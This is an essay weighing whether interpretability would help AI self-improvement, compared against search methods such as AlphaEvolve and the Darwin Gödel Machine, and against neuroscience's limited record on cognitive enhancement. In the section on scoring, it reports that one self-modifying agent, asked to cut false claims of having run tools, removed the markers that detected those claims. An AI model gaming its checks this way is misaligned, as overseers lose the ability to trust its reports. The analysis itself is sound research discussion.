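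Chris Olah hoped for deliberate design, but in 2019 he called ordinary deep learning and neural architecture search (automated search over network designs) "formidable competitors" and thought principled design would need a lot of progress to catch up. He found this somewhat reassuring, because it meant interpretability would be useful in other ways well before it sped up capabilities. His best candidate for a capability gain was fixing checkerboard artefacts, and even that was more about making images look as intended than about raising a benchmark score.

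### Gated layers and divine benevolence

Most current open language models use an MLP that nobody could explain when it was introduced. The ordinary version has two matrices. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions with a third matrix, whose output multiplies the first one's entry by entry:

output = W₂ (f(W₁x) × Vx)

Here f is a function such as the one that sets negatives to zero. With that function, if W₁x is (3, −1) and Vx is (2, 5), the product is (6, 0). Shazeer made the gated layers a third narrower so that all the models had the same number of weights. The ordinary layer reached a loss of 1.677, and the best two gated ones reached 1.633 and 1.636. Repeated shorter runs typically differed by less than 0.01, so the gain was probably not luck.

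Shazeer did not explain why the gated layers worked, and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". The gain still held up when *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) retested many proposed changes to the transformer, with the same kind of gated layer lowering the loss from 1.865 to 1.807.

Explanations came about six years later, and they differ. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, argue that gated layers train faster. A network learns some patterns in its data quickly and others slowly. The quick ones limit how large a training step can safely be, so the number of steps needed grows with the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates. In a simplified two-layer model, the gate reduces this ratio. Lyu and colleagues found that gated and ordinary networks with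 the same error on the training data did about equally well on new data, so the benefit seems to be mainly speed.

In *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*, Queiruga (2026) looks instead at which functions the layer can represent. An ordinary neuron contributes straight-line pieces, while a gated one multiplies two straight lines, which gives a curve containing x². Curved pieces fit smooth functions better, so on a function of one variable, doubling the number of weights cuts the error to about an eighth with gated neurons, compared with about a quarter with ordinary ones.

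Queiruga then used the explanation to design a neuron that multiplies three straight lines. Its error should have fallen to a sixteenth with each doubling. In the experiment it fell to roughly an eleventh, which was still better than the gated layer. This is how understanding is supposed to lead to new designs, but Queiruga tested the neuron only on that one-variable function and warns that the effect may not matter much in large models. On one of the two real datasets, house prices in California, even the ordinary gated layer improved no faster than the standard one. Developers had adopted gated layers long before this work because they scored well.

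### Batch normalization

Gated layers had no explanation. Batch normalization, one of the most widely used techniques in deep learning, had one that failed a later test. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it for image networks. During training, a network processes examples in small batches. For each activation, the method subtracts the batch's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then lets the network learn a new scale γ and offset β:

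new activation = γ × (activation − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

If an activation takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 across a batch, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, before rescaling. With its activations normalized this way, a leading image classifier reached its previous accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

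Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that each layer has to keep adjusting because its inputs change whenever the earlier layers learn. They called this change in inputs internal covariate shift, and expected that holding the mean and spread of the inputs steady would let each layer learn without that disruption.

*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) tested this by adding random noise after each normalization, with a mean and spread that changed at every step. The noise made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalization, yet the noisy network trained much better than that network and almost as well as a normalized network without noise. The paper also measured internal covariate shift by how much a layer's gradient changes when earlier layers are updated, and found that normalized networks often had more of it than networks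 without normalization.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization speeds up training by making the loss smoother. The gradient then changes more slowly as the weights move, so it remains a good guide over a longer step. Experiments soon cast doubt on this explanation too. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that curvature tends to rise to this limit and stay there, with or without batch normalization. One of the earlier results had come from measuring smoothness over a distance 30 times longer than an actual training step. At the real step length, the difference in smoothness vanished, but the normalized network still trained faster. The 2021 experiments used small networks and mostly computed each step from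 all the training data at once, so they don't settle the matter for ordinary training.

The technique kept working while researchers discarded one explanation and disputed the next. This is good evidence that progress doesn't need correct explanations. It also shows that a wrong explanation can lead to a good design, because researchers test the design and keep it only if it works. Someone who edits a trained network and tests less because they trust the explanation doesn't have this protection against a wrong one.

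### Search systems that write code

Olah had architecture search in mind in 2019. The stronger competitors now are systems in which a language model proposes changes to a program, the best known being Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as keeping a population of programs. A language model modifies some of the better ones, an evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats.

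According to *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems, and set a new record on about 20%. One record was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, which applied a 1969 method twice, needed 49. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication routine used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. This is a small case of AI speeding up the training of AI, and it didn't require anyone to examine a model's weights. This kind of search doesn't require Google's resources either, since *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems.

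The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI described in 2025, applies this kind of search to its own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a change will help before making it, whereas this one tests the change. It is a coding agent, a language model combined with a program that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round, an agent from an archive rewrites its own program, and the new version attempts a set of coding tasks. Working versions join the archive even if they score worse than their parents, because a later version might build on them. After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

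The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself without retraining or interpretability by editing only ordinary code, such as its tools for viewing and changing files. This makes it a direct alternative to self-improvement through changes to the weights. Because the language model's weights stay fixed, much of the gain probably comes from eliciting abilities the model already has, and the model limits how far the system can improve.

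Smith's own experiment, from August 2026, tests more directly whether explaining helps. He built an agent that had to follow the scientific method as it wrote software to find short patterns in DNA. Each round, it stated a hypothesis about why a change would help, predicted the new score, made the change and compared the result with its prediction. One of its programs scored 0.842 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.803 for a leading tool, and ran 11 times faster.

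Smith then removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. Seven of ten versions did no better than generating independent attempts with the same language model and keeping the best. The full procedure did worse than the independent attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version gave the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt. On data not used to tune any of the programs, the best program from the loops and the best independent attempt scored within 0.002 of each other.

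Smith concludes that automated research amounts to sampling, selection and remixing, a much broader claim than one independent researcher's work on one task can support. The agent's hypotheses were also guesses about why a program would score better, not reasoning from a measured mechanism. But an AI that explains itself badly would also be guessing, and here such explanations took a lot of resources and added nothing.

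### What a good score costs

Search needs a score, and its advocates sometimes understate how hard it is to define one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working with AlphaEvolve to find the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Running the search was easy by comparison. Research skill is much harder to score than a matrix multiplication.

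A search will also exploit a bad score. When the Darwin Gödel Machine was asked to reduce its false claims of having run tools, one version removed the markers used to detect those claims. Someone has to notice when a score stops measuring what it should, and understanding may help with that even if it contributes nothing to the changes themselves.

Even when a search scores designs accurately, the design it finds may do well only on the task used for scoring. The Evolved Transformer, a 2019 design from architecture search, did well on translation, the task that guided the search. In the 2021 retest, its loss was 1.890, worse than the ordinary transformer's 1.865, and it ran about 20% slower. Shazeer's gated layer, one of a handful of ideas that a person tried by hand, did better in the same test. Later searches can also do better, as with Primer's convolution, which has lasted.

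The new systems also use knowledge to guide their search. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, went through about 2 million programs for one mathematical result, according to Smith, while the newer ShinkaEvolve has set records with as few as 150. Part of the improvement came from choosing more carefully which programs to vary and rejecting near-copies. The language model has also learned a great deal about programming before the search begins. The choice is therefore how much to learn before trying something, and what kind of knowledge is worth the effort to acquire.

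### When understanding pays

Explanations can make search cheaper by reducing the number of things worth trying. Suppose there are N candidate changes and testing one costs c. Testing them all costs cN. Suppose also that some piece of knowledge costs U to obtain and cuts the list to N/k. The total is then U + cN/k, so the knowledge pays for itself when

U < cN(1 − 1/k)

With 200 candidates and k = 10, the knowledge removes 180 trials. At $100 a trial that saves $18,000, which might pay for a few weeks of a researcher's time. At $50,000 a trial it saves $9 million.

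| Candidates left from 200 | Saved at $100 a trial | Saved at $50,000 a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (k = 2) | $10,000 | $5 million |
| 20 (k = 10) | $18,000 | $9 million |
| 2 (k = 100) | $19,800 | $9.9 million |

Most of the saving comes from roughly narrowing the field to 20 candidates. Going from 20 to 2 requires far better knowledge but saves only another 10%. Someone who wants to reduce the amount of search therefore has little reason to pursue mature interpretability, because a partial explanation already provides most of the reduction.

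The formula holds only if the best candidate survives the cut. If it survives with probability q, and the researchers notice when it doesn't and test the rest, the condition becomes U < q × cN(1 − 1/k). An explanation that is right half the time is worth half as much, which is still $4.5 million in the expensive case. If the researchers don't notice the mistake, they lose the improvement.

Understanding is rarely worth its cost when candidates are cheap to try. FunSearch's 2 million programs cost $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing, or less than a tenth of a cent each. An explanation that let researchers skip nine-tenths of them would have saved at most $1,260.

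A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* had doubted that interpretability would advance capabilities, because apart from scale, most progress seemed to come from people tinkering with architectures and keeping what worked. But the commenter argued that interpretability might start to matter more as models grow, because tinkering with larger models is more expensive. Researchers may then look for insight elsewhere, and interpretability is an obvious place.

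This does not follow, because researchers mostly test ideas on small models, as Allen-Zhu did with Canon layers, rather than on full-sized ones. Suppose a trial takes a thousandth of the compute of a full training run. Testing all 200 candidates then takes a fifth of a run. If completely explaining the network takes about as much compute as training it did, as ARC's conjecture allows, the explanation could not save that much in a single search of this size. It would have to guide at least six such searches, even with k = 10. An explanation of one set of weights may be out of date before then if the network keeps changing.

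The argument is stronger for changes that can't be tested on small models, such as repairing an ability that appears only in large ones. It is also stronger when computing power is scarce. With plenty of chips, 200 one-day trials can run side by side and finish in a day, so cutting them to 20 saves money but no time. When chips limit the pace of research, as they do in *AI 2027*, the same cut lets an AI investigate up to ten times as many questions at once.

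### Maximal update parametrization

Setting the learning rate is the clearest case of theory replacing expensive trials. The best learning rate for a small model used to be wrong for a large one, so developers had to either guess or search again at full size, which was far too expensive for the largest models.

Maximal update parametrization, which Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI tested on large language models in 2022, removes much of this problem. The main idea needs only a little arithmetic. Each value in a layer is a sum of n products of a weight and an activation, where n is the width of the layer before it. The usual optimiser for language models, Adam, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large or small the gradient is. These n small changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the sum changes by an amount proportional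 to

learning rate × n

If someone makes the network four times wider and keeps the same learning rate, each step changes a hidden layer's output about four times as much, and training can become unstable. Dividing the learning rate for hidden layers by four corrects this. So if a model of width 256 trains best at a learning rate of 0.008, a model of width 1,024 should train best at about 0.002. The input and output layers need different rules, which the theory also supplies.

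If every layer is scaled correctly, the best settings stay almost the same as the model grows, so developers can find them on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as pretraining it once. Testing even two settings at full size would have required two complete training runs.

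They still searched for the settings. The theory reduced the compute needed for each trial by showing when a small model can be used in place of a large one, so it lowered c but did not change N. It also applies to the next model, unlike an explanation of one network's weights, so the work of developing it is spread over many searches.

But maximal update parametrization explains training, not trained weights. It describes how the size of each update changes with the width of a network, whatever the network learns, and researchers derived it without finding any features or circuits. An AI would still have to train its successor, though theory of this kind could let it do so with much less compute.

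## Why neuroscience has produced little cognitive enhancement

Neuroscientists have been trying to explain the brain, which is also a network, for more than a century, but they have found few reliable ways to make healthy people think better. This may be evidence that explaining a network isn't enough to improve it. How much it counts against AI self-improvement depends on why neuroscience has produced so little enhancement. Some of the reasons have to do with living tissue, while others could apply to any network produced by long optimisation.

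### Smart drugs in healthy people

The best-studied "smart drugs" are methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), modafinil and d-amphetamine. Doctors prescribe them for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies that compared a dose with a placebo in healthy people who weren't short of sleep. They expressed each result in standard deviations:

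effect = (mean score on the drug − mean score on the placebo) / standard deviation of scores

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | Largest effect on one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.43, on recall |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.28, on updating what one holds in memory |
| d-amphetamine | 10 | None found | None found |

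Until the drug wears off, an effect of 0.21 standard deviations moves an average person to about the 58th percentile, and an effect of 0.12 moves them to the 55th. Earlier estimates were much higher. The review *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites a 2010 meta-analysis that put methylphenidate's effect on memory at 1.4. Even so, the review concludes that methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine work no better than computer training, exercise or sleep.

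Researchers who had reviewed the modafinil studies argue in PsyPost's *Modafinil the smart drug leading the charge towards a future of neuroenhancement* (2015) that simple tests may hide some of the drug's benefit. If healthy people already get 95% of the answers right, a drug can add at most five percentage points. Once they took this into account, modafinil's benefits looked stronger and covered more abilities.

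### A harder test

In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues used the knapsack problem, a task that leaves participants plenty of room to improve. Each item has a weight and a value, and the goal is to pack the most valuable set within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg. One item weighs 6 kg and is worth $9, and two others each weigh 5 kg and are worth $7. The first has the most value per kilogram, but packing it leaves no room for the other two, which together are worth $14. With twelve items there are 4,096 possible sets, and simple rules often miss the best one.

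Forty people aged 18 to 35 took each of the three drugs and a placebo, in separate sessions at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which one was given in each session. On average, participants solved about half the problems.

The drugs made people try harder but work less effectively. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved items in or out of the bag about six more times. They were no more likely to find the best answer, and the average value of their answers fell slightly. All three drugs reduced the value that each move added, and people's first full bags became more random. (Modafinil's effects on time and the number of moves were too small to be sure of.)

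People whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo also tended to be less productive than average on the drugs, and vice versa. For methylphenidate, the correlation was −0.43. Day-to-day luck would make the two sets of scores less alike, but it wouldn't normally reverse the ranking. The trial was small and tested only single doses at the high end of what doctors prescribe, but it suggests that a stimulant can make people more motivated without making them better at a hard problem. *Enhancement stimulants* reports that a trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, found no effect on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and other abilities, although the trial was only large enough to detect medium effects.

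### Electric currents, brain training and school

Passing a weak electric current through the scalp hasn't done much better. In 2015, Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on cognition. Critics objected that the analysis included too few studies of each ability to rule out small effects. In 2016, Dedoncker and colleagues reviewed studies of stimulation over part of the frontal lobe and found that healthy people answered faster but not more accurately.

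Brain-training games improve performance at those games. In 2010, Owen and colleagues had 11,430 people train online for six weeks. The participants got better at the tasks they practised, but not at other tasks, even closely related ones. Simons and colleagues reviewed the wider research in 2016 and found little evidence that training helps with distantly related tasks or everyday life.

Schooling works better. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year raises test scores by roughly 1 to 5 IQ points. The estimate depends on the method:

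- Comparing people with different amounts of education, after adjusting for their earlier test scores, gives 1.2 points a year.
- Studying laws that kept children in school longer gives 2.1 points.
- Comparing children born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school gives 5.2 points.

The last figure is the least certain guide to lasting intelligence, because many of those tests covered reading or arithmetic, which schools teach directly, and no study had checked whether the gains persisted into adulthood. The smallest figure is also uncertain, because an early test measures ability imperfectly. Adjusting for it therefore leaves part of the original difference between people, which can look like an effect of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* raises this objection about higher education. But *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's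 disease*, which uses genetic differences to separate cause from effect, also supports a real benefit, of about 2.4 points per year of education.

Methylphenidate's average effect of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points on an IQ scale, roughly the gain from a year of school. The drug's benefit lasts only hours, while some of schooling's benefit was still detectable in people over 70. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't tell whether the gains from each year of school add up in full, or whether education raises general intelligence rather than a set of specific skills. Even so, schooling is the most dependable way to raise test scores, and it resembles post-training. Teachers supply examples and feedback, and the brain adjusts its own connections without anyone knowing which ones changed.

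### Memory prostheses

The best counterexample is a device that helps people form memories. It works in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain where signals pass from a group of neurons called CA3 to another called CA1:

1. Electrodes record both groups while a person memorises pictures.
2. Researchers fit a model that predicts CA1's activity from CA3's, using the trials on which the person remembered correctly.
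3. When the person sees new pictures, the device stimulates CA1 with the pattern that the model associates with success.

In rats, the device replaced a damaged connection between the two groups. *Memory Prosthesis* reports that the rats got a memory task right more than 90% of the time with the device, compared with less than 50% without it. According to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018), the first human trial, which involved eight people, improved memory by 35 to 37% over the patients' baseline. The review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* reports that the model's patterns did significantly better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency.

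Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, analysed 25 patients. They compared patterns meant to help with random patterns or patterns for the wrong kind of picture. These are the shares of pictures that patients recognised later:

| Patients | Number | No stimulation | Matching pattern | Random or wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
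| No head injury | 11 | 70.6% | 81.1% | 71.9% |
| Repeated milder head injuries | 7 | 65.1% | 75.4% | 61.8% |
| Traumatic brain injury | 7 | 70.6% | 80.5% | 60.2% |

The gain was about ten points in every group, so these combined figures don't support Roeder and colleagues' conclusion that patients with head injuries benefited more. In patients with traumatic brain injury, the wrong pattern lowered scores by about ten points, so the content of the pattern seems to matter. One version of the device used a fixed pattern for each of five categories of picture, and its pattern for buildings consistently made memory worse. The researchers left those trials out because they thought the category was badly designed, which makes the results look somewhat better than they were.

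*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) reported mixed results from testing that version on 14 patients. Performance changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, with roughly two improvements for every decline. Nearly all the improvements were in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

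Everyone in these trials had epilepsy that drugs couldn't control. Surgeons had already put electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures began, and the patients did the memory tests while they were in the hospital for this. Nobody has shown that the device would help a healthy person, and few ethics boards would allow the surgery needed to find out.

The prosthesis also doesn't require anyone to know what the recorded neural activity means. The researchers used anatomy to choose where to record and stimulate, and the model imitates activity from successful trials. The closest counterpart in a language model is steering with a vector averaged from activations. *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls memory devices largely exploratory because the mechanisms of human memory are not yet fully understood.

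### How the main drugs were found

No theory of cognition played a part in the discovery of any of the three drugs. Amphetamine came into medical use when chemists wanted a substitute for ephedrine, an asthma drug. In 1937, the psychiatrist Charles Bradley reported giving it to children in his hospital, originally to relieve headaches caused by a brain-imaging procedure. It did little for the headaches, but the children's schoolwork improved.

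Leandro Panizzon, a chemist at the Swiss company Ciba, made methylphenidate (Ritalin) in 1944. Doctors first prescribed it for complaints such as fatigue and depression. Modafinil grew out of work at the French company Lafon in the 1970s. By most accounts, Lafon's chemists were looking for painkillers when they noticed that a related compound made mice unusually active.

Explanations came later, much as they did for gated layers in machine learning. Researchers now know that all three drugs affect dopamine and other signalling chemicals, but Roberts and colleagues say that exactly how the drugs enhance cognition is still unknown. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* describes modafinil's action as less clear than methylphenidate's.

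Guanfacine fits the self-improvement argument better. It was originally a blood-pressure drug. The neuroscientist Amy Arnsten and her colleagues worked out, largely in monkeys, how it strengthens signalling in the prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory. That research led to its use for ADHD, which American regulators approved in 2009. But when Müller and colleagues gave it to healthy men in 2005, it didn't improve their memory or planning. Understanding the circuit helped researchers treat people in whom it worked poorly, without producing a measurable benefit in healthy people.

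### Wiring diagrams and a microprocessor

Perhaps neuroscientists don't yet understand brains well enough. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons. Forty years later, nobody can reliably predict the worm's behaviour from it. This is partly because a connectome shows which neurons connect, but not whether each connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. *Visualizing Weights* compares this to knowing only which weights in a neural network aren't zero. Worm neurons also influence each other through chemicals that spread outside the wiring.

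In 2024, a large collaboration called FlyWire published the connectome, or wiring diagram, of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Researchers built a simple simulation from it, guessing from each neuron's likely chemical signal whether it excites or inhibits others, and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting sugar and starting to feed. A wiring diagram can therefore explain a reflex, but research into how the fly's brain controls walking and flying is only beginning, according to the host of the podcast Mindscape. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

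More data might not be enough. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the chip from an early Atari games console, which has 3,510 transistors, as it started up three games. Unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, they knew every connection and could record every transistor without noise. They also knew how the chip works, because people designed it.

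They then applied standard methods from neuroscience. In one, they removed a single transistor at a time, as if studying a patient with brain damage, to see which games still ran. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Some of the rest stopped only one game. A careless researcher might have concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong, but each transistor does one tiny step of a general-purpose calculation. Other methods found that some transistors' activity tracked the brightness of the screen, and that the chip's overall activity had rhythms like a brain's. These patterns were real, but none revealed how the chip processes information.

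Removing parts may be more informative in a brain than in a chip, because a brain usually tolerates the loss of one neuron and its regions are more specialised than a general-purpose processor's transistors. But the study still gives serious reason to doubt that complete access will produce understanding. Engineers understand this chip in terms of registers, instructions and logic gates, and Jonas and Kording's methods recovered none of those ideas from the data.

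### Changing a brain, and testing the change

Even a perfect explanation of the brain would be hard to use. A pill reaches the whole brain, a current through the scalp spreads across a wide area, and an implanted electrode can affect many neurons around its tip. In animals, researchers can use light to switch chosen neurons on or off, but this requires inserting genes, and it changes the neurons' activity rather than the strength of particular connections. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and no tool can set a chosen million of them to new values.

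Experiments on people are also slow. By the same rule as for comparing two AI models, a trial needs about 400 people in each of two separate groups (16 / 0.2²) to detect a true effect of 0.2. Testing everyone both with and without the treatment reduces the total to about 120, if their two scores correlate at 0.7. Bowman and colleagues had 40 people, and each needed at least three weeks to complete four sessions. People remember tests they have taken, so researchers have to write new versions. Researchers also cannot restore a volunteer's brain from a backup if a treatment does harm, which limits what they may try. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* noted in 2014 that no study had yet followed healthy people who took methylphenidate or modafinil over the long term.

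These obstacles could keep researchers from detecting a good enhancement. But they don't fully explain why so little has been found, because researchers have tested stimulants on thousands of people over several decades, and a large benefit would have been hard to miss.

### Free gains that evolution has already taken

Another possibility is that few easy improvements are left. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg proposed a test for enhancements in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). If a change would be so beneficial, why haven't people already evolved it? They treat the question as a challenge that a good proposal should be able to meet, and allow three sorts of answer:

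- Conditions have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. A hungrier brain could have starved an early human, but that cost matters far less where food is plentiful.
- People value something that evolution didn't select for. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and a talent for pure mathematics may not.
- Evolution couldn't get there in small, useful steps, as with RicG's steel bones.

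A drug that raises dopamine does poorly on this test. Genes already influence how much dopamine the brain releases, so if more of it made everyone smarter without drawbacks, evolution could easily have supplied it. According to *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, too little dopamine makes it hard to focus, but too much can cause impulsive behaviour and weaken control over one's thoughts.

*Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), by the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig, focuses on trade-offs of this kind. A drug that narrows attention helps someone who is easily distracted, but can make someone with good attention miss things. Too much memory can also be a problem. Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian who could recall long lists years later, had trouble recognising faces because he noticed how much they changed from one moment to the next. Hills and Hertwig's account predicts the reversal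 that Bowman and colleagues found, in which the more productive people got worse on the drugs. It also predicts guanfacine's failure in healthy men.

The weakness of this explanation is that someone can usually think up a trade-off after an enhancement fails. Schooling does pass the test, because writing and algebra are much too recent for people to have evolved a talent for them, and evolution left the brain able to learn whatever its surroundings offer.

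### What carries over to artificial networks

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists ways in which Chris Olah found his own job easier than a neuroscientist's, though he admitted to knowing little about neuroscience. Interpretability researchers can record every artificial neuron on millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same neurons later. They have the strength of every connection as well as the wiring. They can switch off a neuron or alter a single weight, and everyone can study exactly the same network, whereas no two animals have the same neurons.

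| Obstacle in brains | Does it apply to artificial networks? |
|---|---|
| Missing data | No |
| Methods that don't turn data into explanations | Yes, in large part |
| No precise way to change connections | No |
| Slow, restricted experiments | Mostly no, except for abilities that take a long time to test |
| Earlier optimisation has used up the easy gains | Probably, but with exceptions |

An AI would therefore avoid several of the worst problems. It could set any weight to any value, test thousands of identical copies that don't remember the last test, and restore the previous version if something broke. If these problems were the only reasons for neuroscience's poor record, we could infer almost nothing about AI from it.

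The microprocessor study is more worrying, because Jonas and Kording had all of Olah's main advantages and their methods still failed. Interpretability has better methods than removing one part at a time, and it has explained some circuits convincingly. But researchers have had complete access to language models for years, so missing data can't be the reason their explanations of the large ones still cover only small parts.

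One of the advantages Olah described has also shrunk. He noted that image networks reuse weights at every position in a picture, which leaves few distinct neurons to study. By his count, the early layers of InceptionV1 had about 1,000, compared with 150 million in the first visual area of a human brain. Transformers also reuse weights at every token, but are far bigger. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers with 49,152 MLP neurons each, a total of about 4.7 million. Most of these neurons probably respond to several unrelated things.

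In some respects, brains may be easier to explain than artificial neural networks. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* argues that a brain's need to save energy encourages it to keep each computation in a small area and a short time. Its regions also specialise in roughly consistent ways, so researchers have some idea of what a given neuron is likely to be doing. An ordinary transformer uses all its weights for every token, whether or not they are needed, so training puts less pressure on it to keep related computations together. However, a single biological neuron is much more complicated than an artificial one.

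### Training as a counterpart to evolution

Bostrom and Sandberg's question also applies to a trained network. If a simple change to a weight would lower the loss, why hasn't gradient descent already made it? For a small change δ to one weight,

change in loss ≈ gδ + ½hδ²

where g is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight and h is the curvature, or how fast that rate itself changes. Late in training, g is usually small. If g is −0.01 and h is 1, the best possible change is to raise the weight by 0.01, which lowers the loss by 0.00005. Raising the weight by 1 would increase the loss by 0.49. Most edits to a single weight, chosen without knowing any better, will therefore do harm or nothing.

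Gradient descent may leave fewer such gains than evolution does. A genome is far too short to specify the strength of every connection in a brain, so evolution can shape them only indirectly, through the rules by which a brain grows and learns. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly to reduce the loss. However, the formula covers only small changes, and the self-improvement argument relies on an explanation mainly to find large, coordinated changes that training would never reach.

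The three answers to Bostrom and Sandberg's challenge suggest where edits might work, and the successful edits described earlier fit them fairly well. Pretraining rewards predicting text, including people's misconceptions, so steering a model towards the truth corrects a mismatch between what training selected for and what users want. StreamingLLM helps when conditions change, because the models weren't trained on texts of millions of tokens. The blank token that cleaned up DINOv2's image patches gave the network something that adjusting its existing weights could not have added.

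On this reasoning, ordinary text prediction is a poor target for direct edits, because training has already adjusted every weight to improve it. Long research projects look more promising. Few training tasks last a month, so training has done little to tune models for them. But the same shortage would make it hard for an AI to tell whether an edit had made it a better researcher.
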